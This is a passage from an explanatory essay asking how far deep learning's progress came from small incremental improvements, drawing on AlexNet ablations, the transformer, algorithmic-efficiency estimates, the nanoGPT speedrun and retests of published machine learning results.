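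**Graphics processors**, or GPUs, draw video games by calculating many pixels at once. Training a network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which can also be split into many simple calculations. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program its GPUs for other purposes. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train a network with 100 million internal numbers up to 70 times as fast as ordinary processors, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs.

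**ImageNet** is the collection of photographs that the contest drew on. Li's group gathered them from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. By 2012 it had over 15 million photographs, whereas most earlier labelled collections had tens of thousands. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far." Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* quotes the journalist Dave Gershgorn, according to whom a leading vision conference let the group present the dataset only as a poster in 2009.

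**Rectified linear units** changed the formula inside each artificial neuron. A neuron adds up its inputs and applies a formula to the total. The older formulas level off at large totals, where changing one of the network's internal numbers barely affects the output, so learning slows down. The new formula, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A small test network with this formula reached a given error rate six times as fast as one with an older formula.

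**Dropout** reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. At each training step, it switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so that no neuron can depend too much on particular others. Training then takes roughly twice as many steps.

### How much did the minor improvements add?

Krizhevsky's team ran several ablations, removing one component at a time to measure its contribution. Splitting a larger network across two GPUs lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Adjusting each neuron's output based on its neighbours' outputs lowered it by another 1.2, and having some layers summarise overlapping regions lowered it by 0.3. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the error from 18.2% to 16.4%.

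If these gains add up, they come to 4.5 points. AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 points, so it would probably have won by about five points without any of them. The rest of its lead came from training a large, deep network on enough photographs. The team didn't publish similar contest figures for the network without rectified linear units or without dropout, but they said they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older formulas, and that the network overfitted substantially without dropout.

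### Re-creating a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created LeCun's 1989 network and improved it with later techniques. This comes close to sending those techniques back in time. Karpathy counted the mistakes on about 2,000 test images of handwritten digits:

| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's re-creation | 82 |
| With a modern formula for measuring the error during training | 87 |
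| Also with a modern method for adjusting the internal numbers | 72 |
| Also with slightly shifted copies of the training images | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |
| The re-creation with about seven times as many training images | 54 |
| All the later techniques and the extra images | 24 |

The original images were lost, so Karpathy used similar ones, which may explain why the re-creation did better than the original. The re-creation made 82 mistakes. The later techniques cut that number by about 60%, the extra data alone cut it by about a third, and the two together cut it by about 70%. Some of the smaller differences, such as between 82 and 87 mistakes, could easily be due to chance.

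Karpathy found that rectified linear units alone made little difference to this tiny network. In AlexNet they made the large experiments possible. A small result can therefore be worth very little until other people build something large enough to need it, which makes it hard to judge when it appears. (Karpathy points out that several other later techniques also matter only in much larger networks.)

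The experiment makes progress look easier than it was, because Karpathy already knew which ideas had worked and could try them quickly. LeCun's network trained for three days on a 1989 workstation, while Karpathy's version took 90 seconds on a laptop. Someone in 1989 would have needed a year to test about 120 variations, which Karpathy could have tested in three hours. Faster computers made larger networks possible and also made small improvements much easier to find.

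No set of small improvements could have produced AlexNet on a 1989 workstation. LeCun's network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image and processed about 168,000 images during training. AlexNet needed about 720 million multiplications per image and processed about 108 million images. Training it therefore took about seven million times as much calculation, which would have taken LeCun's workstation about 60,000 years. To train AlexNet in under a week, researchers needed a system about four million times as fast, so speed had to double about 22 times in 23 years.

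### From LSTMs to the transformer

Today's chatbots use a different design, the transformer, which researchers built mostly from parts published in the few years before it. Earlier language networks usually read one word at a time and kept a running memory of the text. During training, information about an error tended to fade before it reached the early words. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, or LSTM. Its memory cells stay mostly unchanged from one word to the next, and learned gates control what enters and leaves them, so information about errors can travel much further back.

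In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one LSTM to turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to write a translation from that list. But a fixed-length list leaves little room for the details of a long sentence. In the same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this problem with attention. Before writing each word of the translation, their network gives every word in the original a weight and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those words. When it is about to write "noir" in a translation of "the black cat", nearly all the weight should go to "black". Their system performed only about as well as the best older translation software.

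In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the running memory and kept the attention. In their transformer, every word in a sentence can draw on every other word directly. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. If the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold these lists for all the words, the result is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

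The product $QK^{\top}$ gives every pair of words a score, which is high when one word's query matches the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of each query, keeps the scores from becoming extreme when *d* is large. The softmax function turns each word's scores into weights that add up to one, and the network uses these weights to average the values.

Much of the rest was also recent. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks train more easily, came from ResNet in 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's numbers within a steady range, dates from 2016. That same year, Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without a running memory to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vaswani's team mainly added a way to run several attention calculations side by side, a way to mark each word's position, and the decision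 to build a whole translation system without an LSTM.

The transformer scored 28.4 out of 100 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, about two points above the previous best. The gain was modest, but the design became very influential, partly because its advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of compute, as later experiments found.

The transformer is better evidence for the dependence claim than AlexNet is. Without earlier work on attention, Vaswani's team would have had to invent much more, and its members worked in the same field as the people whose results they used. But attention and residual connections were already famous by 2017, so the case is at least as good evidence that large advances build on earlier large advances as it is that minor papers are valuable.

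### What happened to mainstream computer vision?

Some people see AlexNet as the result of decades of small advances. Others think it came from a minority of researchers who kept working on an old idea until computing became cheap, and that most incremental papers in mainstream vision contributed nothing to it.

Mainstream researchers designed their programs' features by hand. A typical program recorded measurements such as the directions of edges in many small patches of a photograph, combined them into a summary called a Fisher vector, and used a standard statistical method to choose a category. This was productive normal science. Xerox used improved Fisher vectors to reduce its error from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and the organisers say such methods still performed strongly in 2014.

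Neural network researchers were outsiders by comparison. LeCun, who stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, recalls that people who still believed in them "were sometimes seen as marginal crazy people", according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group around 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

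AlexNet's reference list fits the view that mainstream methods contributed little. The reprint lists 33 works, about 20 of which concern neural networks. Two papers on Fisher vectors and similar methods are cited only for results that AlexNet beat. Reference lists omit many influences, but Krizhevsky and colleagues had little reason to hide a debt to methods they were comparing with their own.

Mainstream vision research did provide the datasets and contests that made the result convincing. One sceptic recalls telling Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the real-world photographs that vision researchers used. After years of careful measurement on those photographs, a lead of almost ten points was hard to dismiss. This fits well with Kuhn's argument that routine work makes anomalies visible. As with *Lean's Engine Reporter*, it supports publishing comparable measurements more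 than it supports publishing every paper on a slightly better Fisher vector.

Some older methods were also still used as parts of neural systems. In the 2014 contest, one team used an existing method to find regions of a photograph that might contain an object, then analysed those regions with a convolutional network. We can't tell from the organisers' records how many mainstream papers remained useful in this way.

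Citations give a rough indication for machine learning, a neighbouring field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. It compared the wording of titles and abstracts to score how similar each researcher's new papers were to their old ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before 2013, this similarity had almost no relation to citations. Afterwards, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank almost two percentile points lower, but also with slightly more papers. The effect is small, and less cited work may still be useful, but the results suggest that expertise in the older methods lost some of its value and that people who kept using them could still publish.

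### Hardware and luck

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and most attempts to build special chips failed for lack of customers. Researchers eventually used GPUs, which companies had developed for games and film graphics. Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the three-decade delay between the invention of the main algorithms and their acceptance.

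The transformer also fits Hooker's idea. An LSTM has to finish one word before starting the next, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which makes better use of GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that as companies build chips for transformers, it will be harder for other, possibly better designs to compete.

The hardware came from a long series of small improvements. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that chipmakers spent many years making transistors smaller and running more of them in parallel, which is normal science in Kuhn's sense. So AlexNet depended on an enormous amount of incremental work, but much of it was engineering that companies did for customers who wanted faster computers and better games. This history is good evidence that small steps matter, but much weaker evidence that publishing small papers about AI does.

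GPUs made AlexNet possible sooner, but perhaps not decades sooner. Raina's best case was a 70-fold speed-up, and at that rate AlexNet would have needed about a year on ordinary processors. If the speed of ordinary processors doubled every two years, they would have matched the GPUs in about 12 years. An early GPU version of a convolutional network, from 2006, was only four times as fast as the version for ordinary processors, a gap that would have closed in four years at the same rate. Rich companies could also have used more processors. Hooker mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, a task that other researchers did a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

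Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because in 2009 Raina's team trained a network with more parameters than AlexNet. Their network learned from unlabelled data, and the first ImageNet contest was still a year away. This fits what Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the reprint of the AlexNet paper, that Li's group had supplied "the essential missing ingredient".

### Who deserves the credit?

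Krizhevsky and colleagues also credit the people who spent many years developing convolutional networks. Karpathy, who credits thousands of engineers in his Progress Forum post, describes AlexNet as the "final assembly" of their work.

Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, goes back much further. His survey, *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), has more than 555 references and starts with the chain rule, the seventeenth-century calculus behind backpropagation. He traces the first deep learning to research in Ukraine in 1965, and rectified linear units to a 1969 paper by Fukushima.

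Such a genealogy corrects the idea that three people in Toronto invented deep learning. But like the long ancestry of a drug, it can't show which earlier works the breakthrough needed. Parts of it even weaken the case that later work depended on earlier work. If several groups invented backpropagation without knowing of each other's work, none of them needed the earlier papers. Likewise, if Nair and Hinton arrived at rectified linear units independently of Fukushima, they didn't need his work.

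AlexNet also had close rivals. A team in Schmidhuber's laboratory won image-recognition contests with GPU-trained convolutional networks in 2011, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite its design as somewhat similar to their own. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that deep networks had already set records in speech recognition, though these attracted far less attention. So without AlexNet, somebody else would probably soon have shown what deep networks could do.

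### Which parts could AlexNet have done without?

CUDA, ImageNet, rectified linear units and dropout all appeared within six years of each other, so their dates can't show which of them deep learning needed. It's more useful to ask what a researcher could have done without each one.

Without rectified linear units, training might have taken a month instead of five or six days, if the sixfold difference in the small test also holds for AlexNet. Experiments would have been much slower, but a few more years of hardware progress would have made up for it. Without dropout, the team could have tried a smaller network or collected more photographs. These two small results probably made the breakthrough come sooner, as Boyer's definition of a "fruitful" result requires, but they don't seem to have been necessary.

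AlexNet probably could not have worked without a large set of labelled photographs. Earlier collections were too small to train a network of that size without severe overfitting. AlexNet also relied on millions of times more calculation than LeCun's workstation could do, and there was no easy substitute for it.

Researchers could check these estimates by training a large convolutional network on the 2010 contest photographs with different amounts of compute but only the techniques of 1989. If it beat the 2010 winner's 28.2% error rate with compute that a well-equipped laboratory could then afford, data and hardware were enough, and the breakthrough was late because nobody had entered a neural network. If it failed, but adding dropout and rectified linear units let it win, the small papers of 2010 to 2012 deserve more credit than these calculations give them.

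## How much of deep learning's progress since 2012 came from small improvements?

Researchers can measure an improvement in deep learning by how much compute it saves. If an old method needs 100 hours on a certain machine to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 50, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of two. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain depends on the size of the training run. For example, a method might save almost nothing in a small experiment but 90% of the compute in a huge one.

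If improvements don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. Researchers therefore usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. On that scale, one tenfold gain equals about 13 gains of 1.2 times. By this measure, an improvement is small if it saves little compute, however original the idea behind it.

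### Estimates of the total

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That would shorten AlexNet's training from five or six days to about three hours on the same two GPUs. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures and reports that the compute used for training grew about ten million times over a decade. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore account for a little under 40% of the progress in language models, and larger training runs for the rest.

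These totals don't show how many improvements produced them. Ho's team fitted a statistical model, in which efficiency rose steadily with time, to data on hundreds of published models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a thought experiment to explain why this can mislead. Suppose transformers are ten times as efficient as LSTMs in training runs of the size common in 2018, and 100 times as efficient in the larger runs of 2025. If researchers had switched to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, the team's method would still show a tenfold improvement by 2025.

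Ho also doubts such estimates. Writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho reports that they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. Some calculations give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, and at that rate the gain over a year would be 244 million-fold. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

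### Removing one change at a time

To isolate the effects of individual improvements, Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, or internal numbers, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

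| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer method for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each word's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside the neurons | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

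None of these changes halves the compute, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach's team also built a "retro" transformer, which reverts four components to roughly their 2017 versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern network would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. With the switch from the LSTM included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

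Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. The measured benefit of the new engine then includes the damage from that mismatch. Ten papers that each correctly report a 10% gain could therefore yield much less in total than the 2.6-fold improvement calculated by multiplying their gains.

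A separate test gave a somewhat larger figure. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments on a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, together gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson's team estimates that the transformer itself gave a gain of between 10 and 50 for large training runs.

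### Why the transformer's lead grew

To find out which gains grow with scale, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They described the best loss for each design with a curve of the form

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the compute and *A* and α are numbers fitted to the results. The 1.9 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what someone will write next. The value of α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's.

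Because of that difference, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the curves continue, it would have needed about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The retro transformer had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later refinements barely changed how the design scales.

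The other scale-dependent improvement corrected an earlier rule for dividing additional compute between training a larger network and using more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to enlarge the network. Under their rule, 100 times the compute meant a network about 29 times as large and only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, so 100 times the compute should mean a network ten times as large and ten times as much text. People call this "Chinchilla" scaling. Kaplan's experiments had been too small to show the error clearly, and it made little difference until companies started training much larger models.

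Gundlach's team then extended the curves to a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ calculations. That was in line with the trend for notable models in 2023, although the leading models used more.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected scaling rules | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
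| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

In base-ten logarithms, the three gains are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, and the first two make up 88% of the sum. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 also comes from a larger change, mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each word. Gundlach's team took a twofold gain for these designs from other studies, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for the refinements they tested.

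Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. One study it cites estimates a sevenfold gain for a training run of $10^{22}$ calculations, and another estimates a 20-fold gain for a smaller run. If the sevenfold estimate is right, the 2023 total rises to about 12,000-fold, and improvements that don't depend on scale account for only about 3% of it.

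### How far can these experiments be trusted?

The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. The training run assumed for 2023 would need roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the experiments. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored to the measured results. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, so better tuning might also narrow the gap between them.

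The size of the total gain is less certain than the finding that most of it came from the transformer and the scaling correction, which holds in all of these scenarios. Even if Ho's figure of 22,000 is right and small improvements supplied the whole 6.5-fold difference between it and 3,360, those improvements and the 2.6-fold gain would account for only about 28% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

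In small training runs, however, Gundlach's team estimated a total gain of about 76-fold by combining the measured 7.9-fold gain with rough estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers (programs that split text into words and parts of words). The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer supplied a factor of about six, or roughly 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Whether small improvements supplied most of the gain could therefore depend on the size of the training run.

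Scale-dependent improvements also aren't always radical ideas. The transformer was a new design, but it was made largely from existing parts. The scaling correction was a small idea, a change to a ratio, but at 2023 scale it saved more compute than all the tested refinements combined.

Ablations may also undervalue small changes that made large training runs possible. Gundlach's team acknowledges that some refinements make training more stable even though they save little compute. If a 2017-style transformer would have broken down during a huge training run, some of the credit for its 352-fold gain belongs to the later work that kept it stable. Small experiments can't show this, because the old version works well enough at that size.

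Byrnes gives long documents as another example. The original transformer could handle them in principle, but beyond a fairly short length it needed too much memory to be practical. A 2019 change reduced the memory needed but made performance somewhat worse, and later changes recovered most of the loss. Byrnes thinks this progress was very important but has found no good way to express it as a compute multiplier. A multiplier may be the wrong measure for changes that make something practical for the first time, as heparin did for the heart-lung machine.

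### What AI companies report

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. He put many of them at about 1.2 times, some at about two, and a few at about ten. He guessed that together they were improving efficiency about fourfold a year.

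Whether this supports the accumulation of small results depends on how often each kind of improvement occurs, which Amodei didn't say. A company could average a fourfold gain per year from eight small improvements a year, two medium ones a year, or a single tenfold improvement every 20 months. If a company measures each multiplier separately, the combined gain may also be much smaller than the product, as it was in Gundlach's experiments.

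Byrnes finds the fourfold figure hard to believe. Byrnes reckons the figure implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over the seven years Amodei had worked mainly on transformers, even if progress was slower in earlier years. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the scaling correction, amount to less than a tenfold gain.

Double counting might explain part of the difference. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see more chips running at the same efficiency as before. Anyone who counts both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold gain counts the same progress twice.

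Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models, and Amodei has seen results that outsiders haven't. But even if Byrnes is wrong about Amodei's figure, the example matters because much incremental engineering may go into keeping efficiency from falling as systems grow. That work would hardly appear in an estimate of algorithmic progress, although larger training runs would depend on it.

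### How much came from better data?

Gundlach's team didn't test training data, and several people think that data explains most of the progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the best version of this argument is Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Companies used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they select and process text for particular tasks, pay experts to write more, and use large models to produce examples for smaller ones. The last technique can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early small model trained this way, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used for the larger model.

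Patel and Han (2026) tested this argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the designs on the datasets in different combinations, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Again the gains didn't multiply. The latest design and dataset together improved efficiency about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 44-fold.

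Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered less. They think its main contribution was making larger training runs possible, which their small experiments couldn't measure. They also suggest that a large model may be able to use mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. Similarly, Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but stopped helping when there was enough compute.

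The measured benefit of better data also depends on the benchmark. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach suggests that text chosen for its educational value may help on some benchmarks simply because it resembles their questions. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text gives only a two- to fourfold gain if the amount of text stays the same. Using the data better may have helped more. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and might have saved a lot of compute by collecting more text and going through it once.

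The cost of matching GPT-2 is a useful test case because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the later savings came from switching to that architecture. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, nanochat, his project for training small chatbots cheaply, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training that cost about $73. That is about a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

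Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Faster software for the same calculations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These are guesses, chosen partly to see whether plausible numbers could reach 600. If they are roughly right, the factors other than hardware together produced a 100-fold saving without a new design to replace the transformer. Data contributed the most, about 45% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. So small improvements look much more important when progress is measured from 2019 than from 2012, before the transformer.

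Improvements in data are hard to classify as large or small. A new filter may be a minor idea, but collecting and processing the data can be an enormous job, as it was for ImageNet. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI.

These estimates all mainly cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Ho and Berg estimate that the first models trained to reason at length before answering gained as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. This suggests at least one more large step since 2023, although that step also made the models more expensive to run.

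### A race to train a small language model

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Keller Jordan started in 2024, provides a much more detailed history of small gains. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time, all using the same hardware, eight GPUs. The model has about as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2. Every record comes with its code, so the next contestant can start from it.

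*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025 and adds a new one of 6.7 seconds, set in October 2026. The first recorded time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes.

| Records | Time | Speed-up | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 12.6 | 42% |
| The next 74 records | 214 to 67.6 seconds | 3.2 | 19% |
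| A record that combined several changes | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.7 | 9% |
| Brunborg's record | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0 | 30% |

The 74 records in the second row were all incremental improvements, cutting training time by less than 2% on average and by 8% at most. One contestant removed part of the first layer, others installed a newer version of the software, and many rewrote a single calculation to suit the GPUs better. Together these changes made training more than three times as fast, so the competition at that point looked like a nearly perfect example of small gains adding up.

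Then Brunborg's record gave a larger speed-up than all the others since January 2025 combined. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, and Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that lists which token usually follows each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that repeats only occasionally, but most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases. On rare passages, such as one from *Moby-Dick*, Brunborg's model had a loss between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

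This is a breakthrough in measured gain, at least on this task, but the idea had precursors in the competition. An earlier record had stored information about pairs of tokens and saved 5%, and the record just before Brunborg's included a table of longer sequences with 84.6 million rows. Brunborg may not have needed either. The gain may also be much smaller for large models, which can learn from far more text during training and so benefit less from a table of what they didn't learn.

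The same doubt applies to many of the smaller records. Gundlach analysed the competition before the last two jumps and found no improvement whose gain clearly grew with scale. Some may work only at one model size, and Jordan has said that certain tricks probably won't transfer. But when contestants tried the accumulated changes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were nearly as large as on the small one. The speedrun also produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, which has started to replace AdamW in larger models.

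The speedrun also suggests that the published record of small improvements is incomplete. Gundlach's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023 at this scale, while the trend in the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks that some of the difference comes from tricks that only suit the competition, but that the experiments probably also missed some real innovations.

### Small gains without papers

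Most speedrun contestants share their improvements as code, not as papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds, about 28 seconds in total. Many had appeared only in the project's code repository. A contestant can read the code, run it and see the time, which is more than most short papers offer. This is much like *Lean's Engine Reporter* and the open programming contests in which sharing code produced more records.

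AI agents benefit from this openness too. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, described about 10,000 runs in which agents worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas, and they needed other people's small results, in the form of new human records, to keep improving.

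AI companies keep many small gains secret. Amodei says companies regularly find multipliers, but he doesn't say what most of them are. Companies also don't release the text they buy from experts. This fits Boyer's model, in which secrecy is the better choice when the next step is worth much more than credit for the last one. A company that can train a better product for the same money has little reason to explain how.

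A count of small papers may therefore not reflect how much progress came from small improvements. The two largest gains in Gundlach's decomposition, the transformer and the corrected scaling rules, came from published papers, but an unknown number of smaller gains remain private. The count would miss those private gains and include published improvements that nobody uses. To find out how much small improvements contributed, outsiders would need a company's list of the changes it adopted, with the gain from each one at full scale and the gain from all of them together.

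## How many small published improvements in machine learning hold up?

In a typical machine learning paper, researchers change part of a published method and report a slightly better score on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of measuring performance. They include a table comparing the new method with several older ones. Other researchers then try to beat the new score.

Benchmarks make small improvements visible. Two engineers with the same test photographs can quickly agree that one program gets 5.2% of them wrong and another gets 5.0% wrong. But they can't tell from those two numbers whether the improvement came from the idea in the second program's paper.

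A published improvement may have come from tuning the hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a network. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's internal numbers. The best learning rate differs between methods, and researchers mostly find it by trial and error.

In the ImageNet contest, each team tuned its own program. In an ordinary paper, the same people run both the new method and the old ones, and they have more reason to tune the new one carefully. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, but the researchers try 50 learning rates for the new one and copy the old one's learning rate from a paper about a different network. The new method will probably score better, even though every reported number is accurate.

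Chance has a similar effect. If a network's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between training runs, and researchers try 20 useless variants and report the best, that variant will look about 0.75 points better than the original on average.

### Old designs with better tuning

Researchers can check a published gain by rerunning the old and new methods under the same conditions and tuning them equally well. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) did this in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They compared the LSTM, which was then 20 years old, with two newer designs that had beaten it, the recurrent highway network and NAS. NAS was found by an automated search through thousands of candidates.

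A tuning program tried settings for each design and used the results to choose what to try next. The networks had 24 to 28 million parameters. The table gives perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published score | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
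|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The oldest design, the LSTM, came first on both datasets. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of one point was too large to be due to chance, so the LSTM's lead was real under their conditions. They think the highway network gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. NAS did relatively well on Penn Treebank, the dataset its inventors had used to select it, and worse elsewhere, which suggests that the search had partly fitted the design to that dataset. On a third dataset the three designs were much closer, and none matched the best published score, probably because Melis and colleagues trained their networks for only about a tenth as long.

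The same experiments also confirmed two small improvements from 2016. One was a form of dropout for networks that read text word by word, and the other was a single table of word representations for both input and output. Removing the dropout from the best LSTM worsened its score on Penn Treebank by 6.2 points, and removing the shared table worsened it by 4.9. Each made a bigger difference to the score than the choice between the LSTM and either newer design.

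In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues retested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers so that a program can, for instance, find other photographs of the same species of bird. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave's team found that some of these papers had also switched to a better network, or had used the test images to decide when to stop training. With the same network and equal tuning, the improvements were marginal at best.

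Davis Blalock and colleagues studied pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. They found that more than a quarter of the 81 papers they collected didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a summary of several such studies, reports that pruning had not improved in a decade. But Blalock's team concluded only that the comparisons were too inconsistent to tell how much it had improved.

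In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the transformer in one shared program. Most didn't meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly minor changes or ones developed in the same code, so a gain may depend on details of the program that a paper never mentions. But Narang's team generally used the same settings for every modification, so some may have failed because they weren't tuned. The retest may therefore have been too harsh, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

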